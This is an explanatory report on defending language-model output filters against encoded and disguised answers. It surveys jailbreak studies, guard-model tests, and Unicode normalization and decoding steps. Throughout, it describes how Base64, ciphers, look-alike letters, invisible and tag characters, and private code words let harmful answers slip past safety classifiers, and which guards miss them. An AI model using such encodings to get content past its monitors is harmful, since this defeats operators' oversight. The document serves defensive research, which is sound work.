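# Decoding and normalizing AI model outputs before checking them for harm

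## How output filtering works and why encoded text can pass it

Output filtering checks a language model's answer for forbidden content before the user receives it. The filter is usually a harm classifier, a model or program that labels text as allowed or not allowed under a content policy. If the language model writes its answer in Base64, a common way of storing data as letters and digits, the classifier may fail to recognize forbidden content in it, but the user can decode it into English in a few seconds. Defences that decode or normalize the output try to catch such content by turning the answer into plain language before classifying it.

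### One exchange, from request to delivery

Suppose a company runs a cooking assistant and has decided that it must never give out a pancake recipe. A user's request goes first to an input classifier. If that classifier flags nothing, the language model writes an answer, an output classifier checks it, and the system delivers whatever passes. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, describes this layout as a common technique. Input classifiers keep out material that the developer did not intend the application to handle, including attempts to get around its rules. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole chain as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt and the inner filter runs first.

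An exchange can end in four ways: the model answers, the model refuses, the input check blocks the request, or the output check blocks the answer. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) records these outcomes separately for each of its 970 test prompts.

The second check exists because a harmless-looking request can produce a forbidden answer. If a user asks the cooking assistant for something quick to fry from flour, milk and eggs, the input classifier will probably pass the request, but the answer may well be a pancake recipe. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives output filters this job in addition to rejecting harmful prompts, and suggests that they may be easier to design than prompt filters because they have more information. This argument assumes that the filter receives both the prompt and the answer. An output classifier in the narrow sense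 receives only the answer, so it has different information from a prompt filter rather than more.

An output check also works the same way regardless of how the user persuaded the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks for a check that searched each response for a fixed list of secrets, whatever story the attacker told. That check relied on exact matching, so its 0% leak rate does not carry over to encoded text. For example, a search for "pancakes" would find nothing in the Base64 version of the word.

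Checking a request and checking its answer can give very different results. Xin and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 1% of requests disguised as programming tasks, but 53% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers to them. Presumably the model had unscrambled the requests and written answers that the filter could read. It therefore seems risky to let the first check decide whether the second one runs. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* includes a setup like this, in which requests with a harm score below 0.3 go straight to the model and only the answers to requests with middling scores are reviewed. This saves computation, but if a request scores low because the filter could not read it, its answer is never checked.

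Many chat systems send the answer piece by piece as the model writes it, so the output check has to run during the writing. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an output classifier for the AI company Anthropic that estimates, after every token (a word or part of a word), whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the stream when the estimate crosses a threshold. The software around the classifier also affects whether harmful text gets through. While outsiders were trying to break this system for prize money, a bug let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one apparent complete success turned out to depend on that bug. Streaming also limits decoding, because a check that must act before the answer is complete has only part of the encoded text to work on.

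### What the filter sees and what the user can do later

Now let the cooking assistant write its answer in an encoding. The word "pancakes" becomes one of these:

- Base64: `cGFuY2FrZXM=`
- hexadecimal: `70616e63616b6573`
- ROT13: `cnapnxrf`

Hexadecimal writes each letter's number in the standard character table as two symbols, so eight letters become sixteen symbols. Base64 is more compact, turning every three letters into four characters and using an equals sign to pad the last group. ROT13 moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. None of the three strings contains the word "pancakes", and a classifier trained on ordinary English may not connect them with it.

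The user is in a better position than the filter to decode the output. They know what they asked for, probably know which encoding the answer uses, and can take as long as they need to decode it with a free tool. The filter has to run before delivery, and it checks the string without decoding it. If the encoding is public, though, the filter's operator could add a step that decodes the text with the same tool before the check, since decoding it requires no secret.

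In February 2025 Anthropic put a classifier-guarded model online and invited the public to break it, and 339 people tried. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) lists ciphers and encodings aimed at the output classifier among the most successful strategies. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 students in Rome attack Minerva, a small Italian-English model. By contrast, encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of seven families of technique there, at 9.4%. The two exercises differ in almost everything, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that encodings matter most where a filter can decode less than the model it guards.

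### Five kinds of transformation

For filtering, it is more useful to classify text by what a reader needs to recover the original. The terms "encoded", "encrypted" and "obfuscated" are less helpful because people use them almost interchangeably.

| Kind | "Pancakes" in this form | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | `cGFuY2FrZXM=` | The public rule, which anyone can look up |
| Cipher | `sdqfdnhv` | The method and its key (here: move each letter three places) |
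| Private code | "umbrellas", by agreement with the user | The user's own word list |
| Character disguise | "pancakes" with a Cyrillic letter in place of each "a" | Nothing, if the reader is a person |
| Translation | "Pfannkuchen" | German, or a translation program |

The line between encodings and ciphers is not always clear. ROT13 is historically a cipher, but this report counts it as an encoding because its shift is publicly known to be thirteen, so there is no key to find. A shift by an unknown number does have a key, but there are only 25 to try. A cipher with a long random key has far too many possible keys to try them all.

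Character disguises, such as replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а", leave a word easy for people to read, but software can miss it because it compares stored characters, and the two letters are stored as different ones. Converting all the variants to one standard version, the canonical form, before the check solves this. Translated text can also be read without any secret information, but classifiers and translation programs are less skilled in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to learn from.

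Private codes, which replace words with other ordinary words, are especially hard to detect. An answer that uses "umbrella" as a code word has no odd characters and nothing for a decoder to decode. The code may still be detectable because the text makes no literal sense, as in instructions for frying umbrellas in butter. An exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the conversation, may also find the code's word list in the conversation.

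Giarrusso and colleagues group disguises differently, separating surface changes that a person can still read from "linguistic encoding", which includes Base64, emojis, other scripts and low-resource languages. This grouping is reasonable for cataloguing attacks but less so for building a filter, because Base64 needs a decoder and Zulu needs a translator. Look-alike letters also appear in both classes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the Anthropic paper, makes a distinction closer to the one in the table. A reader can understand many disguises, including Base64, without seeing the request, but some substitutions make sense only alongside it.

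### Mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the standard explanation for these failures in *Jailbroken*. A language model learns first from a huge, varied body of text, then from a much narrower set of examples that teach it what to refuse. In the first stage it can pick up a skill, such as reading Base64, that the second stage never covers. When a task relies on that skill, the model still follows instructions, but without refusing harmful ones as it usually would. The paper calls this gap between the model's abilities and its safety training mismatched generalization.

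They applied the same reasoning to filters. A classifier that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag Base64 text in a request or an answer, so they argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they guard. The success rates they reported are out of date because the models they tested, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, have long been superseded, but Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) still cite the explanation in *Unread or Unenforced?*.

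Encoded text can get past a model's refusal training and an output filter for different reasons. The model can read Base64 but has not learned to refuse in it. A small classifier may be unable to read Base64 at all, in which case more examples of what to block will not help. One remedy is a larger classifier. Another is to decode the text before the small classifier checks it, which takes less compute but works only for the encodings the decoder supports.

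### Tests on prompts and tests on outputs

Many studies of encoded text encode only the user's request and don't test encoded answers. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a defence that decodes and normalizes text before checking it for harm. It puts a Base64 decoder, a routine for simple shift ciphers and a translation step in front of Llama Guard, a guard model (a language model trained to detect harmful text). They tested it on more than 22,000 prompts but no outputs. Zhang and colleagues also encode only prompts, and state that their results are not evidence of what the generating model would do.

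Some of this carries over from requests to answers. `cGFuY2FrZXM=` decodes to "pancakes" whether a user or a model wrote it, so a decoder that works on clean requests should also work on clean answers. Likewise, a classifier that can't interpret Base64 in a request is unlikely to do better with an answer.

Percentages from prompt studies do not carry over to outputs. In a prompt study, a program normally encodes the text without mistakes, whereas in an output study the language model has to encode it and sometimes makes errors. Wei and colleagues labelled their results by hand partly because many outputs were obfuscated or contained encoding errors. They also tested encoded requests, encoded answers and the two together as separate conditions, and got different results for each. Disguising its answers can also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult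 science questions under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. An encoded answer can therefore pass a filter and still be a bad answer, which a test of prompts alone can't show.

### What the tests count

The block rate is the share of harmful items that a check flags. Some papers call it the detection rate or the defence success rate. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the check flags. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the user gets a harmful answer.

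Zhang and colleagues note that evaluations of guard models often report attack success as one minus the block rate. For a whole system, this figure can be badly wrong. In an invented example, a tester makes 100 attempts to get a pancake recipe in Base64. The model refuses 30, garbles 10 beyond recovery and writes 60 usable recipes, of which the output check flags 45. The block rate on usable recipes is 75%, so the shortcut gives an attack success rate of 25%. But only 15 of the 100 attempts got a usable recipe past the check, so the actual rate is 15%.

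The "pass rate" that Xin and colleagues report can mislead in a similar way. It is the share of attempts that a filter flags at neither stage, including attempts that the model refused. For one attack on GPT-4 Turbo, 27% of attempts passed OpenAI's filter at both stages, but the judge model found only 6% of the answers harmful.

A block rate also means little without the false alarm rate. Xin and colleagues found that, on unencoded prompts, the classifier PromptGuard flagged 100% of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, while Llama Guard flagged 96% of the harmful ones and 6% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts in that test matched the harmful ones in topic, which makes them harder to classify than everyday traffic. The 6% is therefore not comparable to rates measured on production traffic, such as the 0.05% that the system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged in a trial run.

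Zhang and colleagues insist that when a filter is tested on encoded text, the harmless items must be in the same encoding. Suppose a filter meant to catch pancake recipes flags 90 of 100 of them in Base64. If it also flags 90 of 100 waffle recipes in Base64, it has learned to flag the encoding rather than pancake recipes. The filter should also be tested on plain text, because the two guard models in their study differed by 22 percentage points in how often they flagged harmless, unencoded prompts.

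*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that the measured effectiveness of a defence depends on how harmful answers are identified. Encoding makes answers hard to read for the person or program judging them, as it does for the filter. In the public trial of 2025, the automatic grader refused to grade about 10% of the submissions for one question. Anthropic estimated that about 1% of those would have counted as successes after extra steps to undo the disguise and a switch to a grading model without refusal training. Encoded refusals can also be miscounted as answers. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* recognizes refusals by searching for 14 stock patterns, and a refusal in Base64 would match none of them.

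## Whether a harm classifier can read encoded text by itself

Many harm classifiers are language models, so they may be able to decode some text without a separate tool. Suppose the pancake filter receives a recipe in Base64 and labels it "safe". It may have failed to decode the recipe, or it may have decoded it and still chosen the wrong label. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues call the first a capability failure and the second a policy failure.

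If the classifier couldn't read the encoded text, it needs a decoder in front of it, or it has to learn the encoding. If it could read the text but didn't enforce the rule against it, its developer can retrain it to do so. A decoder isn't necessary in that case, but it may still improve the result because classifiers usually do best on plain text. The block rate can be the same in both cases, so an operator can't use it to choose a remedy.

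### What two guard models block

Zhang and colleagues tested two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 (about 8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (about 7 billion), on JailbreakBench, a public test set that pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. Both guards classified every request in plain text and under 19 transformations. A fixed sentence before the transformed text named the encoding but did not ask the guard to decode it.

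The table shows how many harmful requests each guard blocked out of 100. Each figure in the plain-text row is the sum of the guard's false alarm rate and the gap the paper reports between harmful and harmless requests.

| Transformation | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain text) | 98 | 99 |
| Twelve byte and character codes | 0–2 | 0 |
| Characters in reverse order | 0 | 0 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
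| Look-alike letters | 92 | 75 |
| Invisible characters between the letters | 83 | 71 |
| Accents and other marks added to letters | 79 | 25 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 |
| Invisible "tag" characters | 0 | 0 |

The twelve codes include Base64, hexadecimal, Morse code and several letter substitutions. Zhang and colleagues call all of them ciphers, although nine of the twelve need no key. Llama Guard blocked two requests in ROT13, but otherwise neither guard blocked anything in any of the twelve codes. An operator therefore can't rely on guards like these to flag unreadable text as suspicious.

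Results on the character disguises were mixed. Full-width letters are wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting, and people can read them easily. When given the same harmful requests in these letters, Llama Guard blocked 85 and WildGuard, a guard of similar size, blocked none.

### Looking for content inside the guard

A guard with a block rate of zero may still have recovered the content. To find out, Zhang and colleagues examined the guards' activations, the numbers that each layer of a language model computes for every token. If a guard recovers the content of an encoded harmful request, its activations should carry some of the same information as they do for harmful requests in plain text.

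They looked for that information with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results into a single score. They chose the weights so that harmful plain-text requests scored higher than harmless ones, then applied the same weights to the encoded requests. Fitting a new probe to the encoded requests would have defeated the purpose, because it could use any difference between the harmful and harmless strings, whether or not the guard had decoded anything.

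The probe took readings at two positions in the text for each of the guards' 32 layers, giving 64 combinations of layer and position. For each encoding, Zhang and colleagues kept the combination that best separated harmful from harmless requests. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

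The guard's own verdict came from the same run. A request counted as recovered if it scored higher than 75% of the harmless requests in the same encoding. If the guard recovered a harmful request but still labelled it safe, this counted as an enforcement failure.

### How the controls shrank the findings

Much of the guards' apparent ability to read encoded text came from flaws in the measurement. The obvious way to check a probe is to shuffle the "harmful" and "harmless" labels many times and measure how well it separates them by chance. The probe passed this test on 17 of the 19 transformations for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. Combined with the block rates, these results would have suggested that both guards can read most encodings but still let the harmful content through.

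One flaw was that the harmful requests were longer, averaging 86 characters against 74 for the harmless ones, and the encodings preserve the difference. A probe can therefore do better than chance by picking out longer strings. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled labels only among requests of similar length, the number of measurable transformations fell to 6 for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard.

Zhang and colleagues next ran a control with the guards' base models, the general language models from which developers trained the guards. A guard's format allows it only to classify, but its base model can also write out decoded text on request. Llama 3.1 8B, the base of Llama Guard, recovered no requests under 12 of the 19 transformations, and Mistral 7B, the base of WildGuard, recovered none under 14. If a guard can't read what its base model can't read, the probe's results on those transformations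 show how well it scores when there is no decoded content to find. The researchers used those scores as a baseline and required the probe's scores on the remaining transformations to exceed it by a margin. Four transformations met this requirement for each guard.

The floor removed the largest effect in the paper's first analysis. On one simple letter shift, the probe had indicated that Llama Guard recovered 77 of the 100 harmful requests, yet it blocked none of them. The base model could not decode any of the requests in that shift, so the effect was probably an artefact. According to the paper, a high recovery rate with a block rate of exactly zero is a sign of a false positive with this method.

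The probe could also score well by recognizing individual requests, because the encoded requests were transformed copies of the ones used to fit it. Zhang and colleagues therefore refitted it on half of the plain-text requests and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, averaging over 200 random splits. The highest AUROC dropped from 0.985 to 0.845. Full-width letters no longer passed for Llama Guard, which left three measurable transformations for that guard and four for WildGuard.

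A separate check on the verdicts then ruled out one of WildGuard's four forms, the added accents and marks. WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful requests in that form, but it also blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain-text requests that carried the same introductory sentence. Its blocks on the encoded requests are therefore weak evidence that it understood them. The remaining three forms, which were the same for both guards, were look-alike letters, invisible characters and reversed word order. Reversed word order leaves every word intact and served only as a comparison.

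### What survived

The clearest enforcement failure was on text with invisible characters between the letters. Llama Guard recovered but still passed about 8 in 100 harmful requests, and WildGuard about 7. Across the random splits, the rate ranged from 2 to 16 in 100 for Llama Guard and from 2 to 14 for WildGuard. With look-alike letters, the rates were 3 in 100 for Llama Guard and 4 for WildGuard, and both ranges included zero.

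Llama Guard missed 17 of the 100 requests with invisible characters, and roughly half of those misses were enforcement failures. WildGuard missed 29, about a quarter of which were enforcement failures. Both shares are probably underestimates, because a probe that can't rely on memory tends to fail to detect some recovered content. Without the memory control, the count of enforcement failures would have been 17 for Llama Guard, which is all of its misses, and 23 for WildGuard.

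The probe shows that the activations contain information about harm, but the guard may not be able to use it when choosing a label. Zhang and colleagues propose removing that information and checking whether the label changes, but they did not run this experiment.

Deleting the invisible characters before the check is a simple fix whichever failure is responsible. It should restore the guards' plain-text block rates of 98 and 99, but also their plain-text mistakes. WildGuard flagged 45 of the 100 harmless requests in plain text but only about 23 with invisible characters, so deleting them would probably raise its false alarm rate.

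### Why the twelve codes remain unmeasured

Zhang and colleagues report Base64 and the other eleven codes as "unmeasured" rather than unreadable to the guards. A linear probe detects only information that a weighted sum can pick out at the layer and position being probed. The guard might hold the content in a more complicated form, spread it over several tokens, or represent it at another layer or position.

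This caution is justified for claims about what happens inside the guard, but it matters less when deciding whether to add a decoder. Where the base model recovers nothing, the guard is unlikely to do better unless safety training happened to teach it the encoding, so it probably misses those transformations because it can't read them. Even if the guard does represent the content in a form the probe can't detect, it isn't using that content to block the text. In either case, a decoder would replace text that the guard almost never blocks with text that it blocks nearly every time.

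### Stronger judges

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard date from 2024, and larger models can decode more. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer systems on the same 200 JailbreakBench requests. Five were general language models instructed to act as judges: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of GLM-5. The sixth was JEV, a commercial judge from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for a fixed set of questions and writes no text. When the requests were in plain text, the six systems flagged 79 to 89 of the harmful ones and 9 to 27 of the harmless ones.

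The researchers then rewrote the harmful requests in five ways: a Chinese translation, digits in place of letters, invisible characters, look-alike letters and Base64. For each judge, they measured what share of the requests it had flagged in plain text now passed. For the Chinese version, the share was 8% to 14% across all six judges. JEV passed 10% in Base64, 9% with digits for letters and none with look-alike letters. Both of the older guards blocked nothing in Base64.

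That contrast is large, but it comes from two studies with differently worded prompts. Li and colleagues put an instruction to decode and follow the string before the Base64 text, whereas Zhang and colleagues only named the encoding. One of JEV's questions is whether a message tries to get around the assistant's rules, and such an instruction might trigger it even if JEV could not decode the string. The test can't rule this out because it included no harmless requests in Base64. The same study included Llama Guard 3 in other tests but not this one, so there is no direct comparison.

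The small differences between judges also call for caution, because some of the 8% to 14% for Chinese may be ordinary inconsistency. When Li and colleagues sent the same plain-text requests again, the five general models changed their decision 5% to 9% of the time, and JEV 1% of the time. An earlier run showed a much bigger gap, with JEV passing 8% of the Chinese requests and the other judges 23% to 38%, but the model translating the requests had silently refused 43% of them. The gap disappeared once every request had a real translation. Anyone who tests a classifier on transformed text should first check that the transformed items still contain the original content.

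### Training on encoded examples

A developer can also train a classifier on encoded text. The examples are easy to make because encoding a text doesn't change its correct label. If a pancake recipe is forbidden in plain text, it is also forbidden in hexadecimal, and a short program can produce thousands of such pairs. Zhang and colleagues argue that further training can't help a classifier judge a message it can't read, but their argument is about training on verdicts. Training the model to read an encoding could work if the model is large enough to learn it.

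Anthropic's classifiers come close to this approach. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to generate harmful and harmless requests and answers, then varied them through translation, paraphrase, different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), known jailbreaking techniques and combinations of these. They don't name any particular encoding when describing the training data, and they say in a footnote that they left out certain details to protect the system. Their test set included ciphers, and they mention that some of its text modifications also appeared in training. Those modifications could have been only translation and paraphrase, so it is unclear whether the classifiers were trained on Base64.

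In automated tests, the guarded system blocked more than 95% of attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%. This is good evidence that the training carries over to new kinds of request. It is weaker evidence about encoded answers, because the researchers held out ways of writing the request, and they note in their appendix that the output classifier may already have seen the kinds of answer those requests produced. The 95% figure also combines many kinds of attempt, so the rate for encodings could be higher or lower.

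Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from five sizes of model and found that larger ones caught more harmful content at the same false alarm rate. For requests, larger classifiers also lost less accuracy on new techniques compared with familiar ones. Training on more kinds of transformation generally helped too. These results fit the idea that a larger model already has some decoding skill, and that training teaches it to apply the content rules to what it decodes.

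Training did not close the gap entirely, since encoded answers still succeeded in Anthropic's public trial. One reason may be that output classifiers are often small because they have to run on every token. In the version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the output classifier was smaller than the input classifier. Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block requests to set up a coded exchange, which avoids the need to read the coded answer. The successor system uses an exchange classifier instead.

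### Which classifiers benefit from a decoder

A perfect decoder can raise a classifier's block rate on encoded text at most to its block rate on plain text. For Llama Guard 3 and Base64, that would mean blocking 98 more harmful requests in every 100. For JEV, it would mean catching about 8 more of the 79 requests that it flags in plain text. Both figures come from requests, so the gains on answers may differ.

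An external decoder is most useful in front of small guard models, which fail almost completely on common encodings and could perform about as well as they do on plain text once the input is decoded. Yang and colleagues' DecipherGuard, which puts a decoder in front of Llama Guard, showed gains of this kind on requests. The little evidence available suggests that a decoder helps a large judge less, mainly by guarding against occasional misses. For a classifier trained on encoded examples, the benefit depends on which encodings the training left out. An operator who buys such a classifier may have no way to look up which encodings those are, but can test for gaps by sending it the same harmful and harmless texts in plain and encoded form.

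Some systems combine a small classifier with a large one. In one design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a small classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a model roughly three times its size. If the small classifier can't read an encoding and doesn't flag the text, the larger model never receives it, even if that model could have decoded it. The decoder therefore has to run before the small classifier in such a system.

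## What a canonical form is and how character disguises are removed

A filter can undo character disguises by converting every variant of a text to the same canonical form before checking it. The general name for this step is canonicalization, but programmers usually call it normalization when it deals with characters.

### What makes a form canonical

Converting text to lower case is a simple canonicalization. "Pancakes", "PANCAKES" and "pAnCaKeS" all become "pancakes", so a search for the lower-case word finds all three.

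The exact definition starts from a decision about which texts count as equivalent. A function c is a canonicalization for that decision if, for all texts x and y:

- c(x) is equivalent to x;
- whenever x and y are equivalent, c(x) = c(y).

Since c(x) is equivalent to x, the second condition gives c(c(x)) = c(x), so applying c a second time changes nothing. This property is called idempotence. Texts that are not equivalent have different canonical forms, because two texts with the same form would both be equivalent to it and therefore to each other.

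Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has normalization forms that meet this definition. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) lists uniqueness, meaning that all equivalent strings share one form, as by far the most important design goal. It notes that idempotence follows from uniqueness.

Home-made cleaning steps often produce text that isn't canonical because a second pass would change it again. For example, a filter that deletes every "pan" in a single pass turns "ppanan" into "pan", which a second pass would delete. Two steps that each work alone can also fail in combination. Unicode normalization doesn't combine a letter with its accent if an invisible character sits between them, so if a later step deletes that character, the text needs normalizing again. An operator can look for such faults by running the whole chain on a large sample, running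 it again on the output, and comparing the two results.

A harm filter should treat two texts as equivalent if a reader would take them for the same text. No table fully captures this equivalence, so the steps below only approximate it.

### Checking after normalizing

The non-profit organization MITRE maintains a catalogue of common software weaknesses. One entry, *CWE-180*, describes an error that a filter's designer can easily make. The program checks data before canonicalizing it, and so misses data that becomes forbidden afterwards. In MITRE's example, a program should open files only in the folder `/safe_dir/`, so it checks that the requested path starts with that name. The path `/safe_dir/../` passes this check, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the computer resolves the path to `/`, the top folder of the disk. The program should resolve the path first and then check the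 result.

The same error has occurred with Unicode. The online guide *Unicode issues* reports that in 2007 attackers used full-width characters to get past security checks. Normalization can turn a full-width slash into an ordinary one, so a check that runs before normalization misses the slash that the program later acts on.

When a model's output contains disguised characters, the user mentally converts them to their canonical form while reading, after the output filter has checked the text. The filter therefore has to make the same substitutions before its check.

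MITRE's *CWE-174* describes programs that decode the same data twice, which weakens any check between the two decodings. Web addresses, for example, can write a character as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. `%2570ancakes` decodes to `%70ancakes`, which decodes to `pancakes`, so a search for "pancakes" after the first decoding finds nothing. MITRE advises programmers to decode before the check and not to decode the same input again. A web application can follow this advice because it does its own decoding, but the operator of an output filter can't control how many times the user decodes the answer. This is one reason to decode repeatedly before checking.

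### Lossless steps first, with the original kept

Every canonicalization discards some information, if only which variant the writer used. For a filter's purposes, a step is lossless if the discarded information doesn't affect the meaning. Replacing a full-width "p" with an ordinary one is lossless. Replacing the digit 4 with "a" is lossy, because the writer may have meant four.

Lossless steps should come first because a lossy step can destroy information that later steps need. For example, `cGFuY2FrZXM=` no longer decodes to "pancakes" after it is converted to lower case, because Base64 is case-sensitive. Lower-casing is harmless in most English prose, so whether a step is lossless depends on the text.

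*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) applies this rule to a different problem, AI agents that hide stolen data in their outgoing messages. The canonicalizer first removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and standardizes spacing. Detectors then search for credentials and for Base64 or hexadecimal strings. Lossy steps that replace synonyms or rephrase the message run only after the detectors, so the detectors measure the agent's wording before it is rephrased. However, they can't count the invisible characters that the canonicalizer has removed.

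Normalization can also delete hidden text that the classifier needs to check. Unicode contains invisible "tag" characters that mirror the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, and someone could write a whole pancake recipe in them. If a normalizer deletes the tag characters, the classifier receives an empty text and passes it. If the system then delivers the original answer, it delivers the hidden recipe too.

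One solution is to deliver the normalized text, as Metere's monitor does. This keeps hidden content from reaching the recipient, but the recipient also gets any errors the normalization introduced. For a general assistant, it seems better to normalize a copy, classify both the copy and the original, and deliver the original only if both pass. The operator can then normalize more aggressively, because damage to the copy matters only if it causes a false alarm.

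Two checks produce more false alarms than one. If the classifier flags 2% of harmless originals and 3% of their normalized copies, the combined rate lies between 3% and 5%, depending on how often it flags both versions of the same text. The operator can skip the second check when normalization changes nothing. That should cover many English answers, since none of Unicode's normalization forms changes text made only of ASCII characters (unaccented letters, digits and basic punctuation).

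### One disguised word, step by step

The word in this table has five disguises: a full-width "p", a Cyrillic "а", a zero-width space (an invisible character, shown here as ◦), ordinary spaces between the letters, and digits in place of two letters.

| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Disguised text | `ｐ а n◦ c 4 k 3 s` |
| Apply Unicode's NFKC | `p а n◦ c 4 k 3 s` |
| Remove invisible characters | `p а n c 4 k 3 s` |
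| Replace look-alike letters | `p a n c 4 k 3 s` |
| Close up spaced letters | `panc4k3s` |
| Reverse digit spelling | `pancakes` |

Of the Unicode normalization forms, NFKC merges the most variants into ordinary composed characters. It first replaces characters with simpler equivalents, so "é" becomes "e" plus an accent, a full-width "ｐ" becomes "p", and the joined "ﬂ" in "ﬂour" becomes "f" and "l". It then puts multiple accents on a letter into a fixed order and recombines letters and accents wherever Unicode has a single character for the pair. NFC, a milder form, merges only different ways of storing the same character, so it leaves the full-width "ｐ" unchanged. The Unicode Consortium suggests stronger normalization, such as NFKC, for loose matching, which a filter needs.

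NFKC converts full-width letters back to exactly the plain letters they stand for, so once it has run, WildGuard should block harmful text written in full-width letters as often as it blocks the same text in plain letters. But NFKC leaves the Cyrillic "а" in place because it is a separate letter from the Latin "a".

When a filter checks an answer while the model is still writing it, joining two normalized pieces can produce unnormalized text, for example if one piece ends in "a" and the next begins with an accent. Renormalizing the characters around each join is enough to fix this.

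**Invisible characters.** The normalizer should delete the zero-width space in the example, but other invisible characters need different treatment. Tag characters can spell out text, so the normalizer should convert them into the letters they correspond to. Direction controls can make "sekacnap" appear on screen as "pancakes". Deleting the control leaves "sekacnap", which a small guard model is unlikely to recognize, so the normalizer must first put the letters in the order the reader sees.

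**Look-alike letters.** The standard tool is the "skeleton" in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39. To compute it, a program:

1. splits accented characters into letters and accents;
2. removes invisible characters;
3. replaces every remaining character with its prototype, the character that a published table lists as representing everything of that shape;
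4. splits accented characters again, because the replacements may have introduced new ones.

Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are identical. If the text has right-to-left letters or direction controls, the program arranges the characters in display order before computing the skeleton. The table has about 6,565 mappings, according to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. Computing the skeleton of a skeleton leaves it unchanged, although this failed in some cases with versions of the data before 7.0.

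A skeleton is meant for comparing names and is hard to read. The table maps "m" to "rn" and the digit 1 to a small "l", so "maple syrup" becomes "rnaple syrup". The Unicode Consortium warns against using skeletons to normalize identifiers such as usernames. A filter with a list of forbidden words can still use skeletons if it computes them for both the list and the text. For a classifier that reads whole sentences, it makes more sense to apply only the mappings from other scripts to basic Latin letters and leave ordinary English characters unchanged. paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc* describes an implementation that omits the "m" mapping to reduce false positives.

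The order in which NFKC and the look-alike table run matters for the 31 characters they map differently. One is the old long s, "ſ", which the table maps to "f" because of its shape and NFKC maps to "s" because of its meaning. If NFKC runs first, "pancakeſ" becomes "pancakes"; if the table runs first, it becomes "pancakef".

A program can undo letter spacing by finding runs of single letters separated by spaces and joining them. It has to guess where words end unless the writer left wider gaps between them, because "t h i n p a n c a k e s" becomes "thinpancakes". It also needs a minimum run length, or it will join the labels in "options A B C".

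**Digits for letters.** To undo this substitution, a program replaces 4 with "a", 3 with "e", 0 with "o" and so on. This step should run after the spaces are removed, because a standalone "4" looks like a quantity, whereas the 4 in "panc4k3s" is clearly part of a word. The rule can still make mistakes within words, such as turning "4tbsp" into "atbsp". The digit 1 can stand for either "i" or "l", so a program can check both readings or keep the one that forms a dictionary word.

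### What normalization did for a Polish classifier

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, measured how well such steps work when applied before a small classifier for Polish text. Baszta has 124 million parameters and gives each text yes-or-no labels for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The normalizer replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, joins spaced-out letters, shortens runs of repeated characters and changes digits used as letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged.

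They disguised 520 Polish prompts in six ways and counted how many of the 2,600 labels differed from those on the undisguised prompts. The table also gives the macro F1 score. F1 combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and "macro" means the average over the five categories. The score on undisguised prompts was 0.496.

| Disguise | Labels changed, without → with normalization | Macro F1, without → with normalization |
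|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% → 0.0% | 0.477 → 0.496 |
| Digits for letters | 7.1% → 2.4% | 0.415 → 0.471 |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% → 2.4% | 0.409 → 0.485 |
| Repeated characters | 14.6% → 3.0% | 0.296 → 0.476 |
| Polish accents and marks removed | 2.6% → 2.6% | 0.486 → 0.486 |
| Several disguises combined | 12.4% → 7.8% | 0.343 → 0.426 |

Look-alike letters were the only disguise that normalization neutralized completely, probably because Polish doesn't use Cyrillic or Greek letters, so the program can replace every one it finds without guessing. Spaces, repetitions and digits can all appear in genuine text, and a few percent of labels stayed wrong for each of these disguises.

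Normalization left the most errors in text with the combined disguise, where it recovered only about half of the lost F1 score, compared with about 90% for repeated characters alone. Perhaps a wrong guess at one step makes the next step more likely to fail, though Górski and colleagues don't test this.

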